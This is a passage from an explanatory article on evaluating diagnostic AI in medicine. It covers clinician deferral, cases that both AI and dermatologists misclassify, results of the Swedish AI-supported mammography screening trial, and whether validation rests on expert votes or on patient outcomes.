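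Deferral doesn't help with cases that both the model and the doctors get wrong. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both had consistently misclassified. Agreement between dermatologists was 0.28 for these images and 0.46 for a control set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a study of nail disorders, dermatologists tended to get the same cases right as each other, and so did AI systems, but there was little overlap between the cases each group got right. This would be a good basis for complementarity, but the estimate of agreement between the groups was very imprecise (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to 0.43).

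All the CoDoC results come from simulations using decisions clinicians had already made. Radiologists who received only the deferred scans might read them differently, for example because they expected more of them to show cancer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can test a whole system in use, including how radiologists respond to it. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial in Sweden tested whether an AI risk score could show which mammograms need only one radiologist.

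In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software called Transpara to score each examination from 1 to 10. About a tenth of examinations received each score.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Other help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | none |
| 8–9 | one | marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | two | marks on suspicious areas |
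| Highest 1% of examinations | two | marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists could see the score for every examination, and they first read the images without the marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The score estimates the risk of cancer, not how unsure the software or a radiologist is. In earlier studies, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. At the trial's detection rate, that would be five or six cancers per 100 women with a score of 10, and fewer than one per 1,000 among the rest. When cancer is this rare, the riskiest examinations are mostly the most uncertain too. But an examination with a 95% chance of cancer would still go to two radiologists, even though its predictive entropy is lower than that of an examination with a 6% chance.

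The software's developers also used biopsy results, rather than doctors' votes, to mark more than 10,000 cancers in its training data. These included some cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed. A model trained on the radiologists' original decisions would have learned to classify those mammograms as clear.

The trial randomised 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

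| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not establish a reduction.

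The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). Chance could explain part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, but finding them would still raise the measured sensitivity. However, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is evidence against the extra cancers being harmless.

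The trial tested the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together, so it can't separate their effects. One centre did all the reading, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. A hospital with less experienced staff might get different results from the same software.

### Checks with expert votes and checks with outcomes

A hospital considering a diagnostic model can answer some questions by having several experts judge the same cases, but to answer others it needs to know what happened to the patients.

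| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model flag cases on which doctors disagree? | Several independent diagnoses per case |
| Does the best model change when the reference diagnosis is in doubt? | Several independent diagnoses per case |
| Of patients given an 80% risk, do 80% have the disease? | Outcomes |
| Who is right when the model is sure and doctors are divided? | Diagnoses and outcomes |
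| Which cases should go to a doctor? | Model scores, doctors' decisions and outcomes |
| Does using the system improve care? | A trial, or a close comparison of outcomes with and without it |

Checks based on votes require a record of which expert gave which diagnosis. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compares models with individual dermatologists, using a public dataset of 716 cases, each reviewed by three dermatologists. In 318 cases, all three considered the images good enough to grade, but the researchers could reconstruct the separate diagnoses for only 78 of these. Those 78 were more ambiguous than the 240 excluded cases, so results on them may not apply to ordinary patients.

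Outcomes can be uncertain too. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists examined 73 skin specimens to distinguish a skin cancer from a common wart. All six agreed on only 43 specimens, and they split three to three on five. In four cases, most of them favoured a wart although the reference diagnosis was cancer. When tissue is this hard to interpret, a hospital should have several pathologists examine it, or follow the patient, before treating the biopsy result as correct.

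The hospital must also track outcomes for patients whom the system cleared, or it won't learn about cancers that both the model and the doctor missed. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 250 cancer cases. At the rates in the Swedish trial, it would have to screen about 31,000 women and wait two years.
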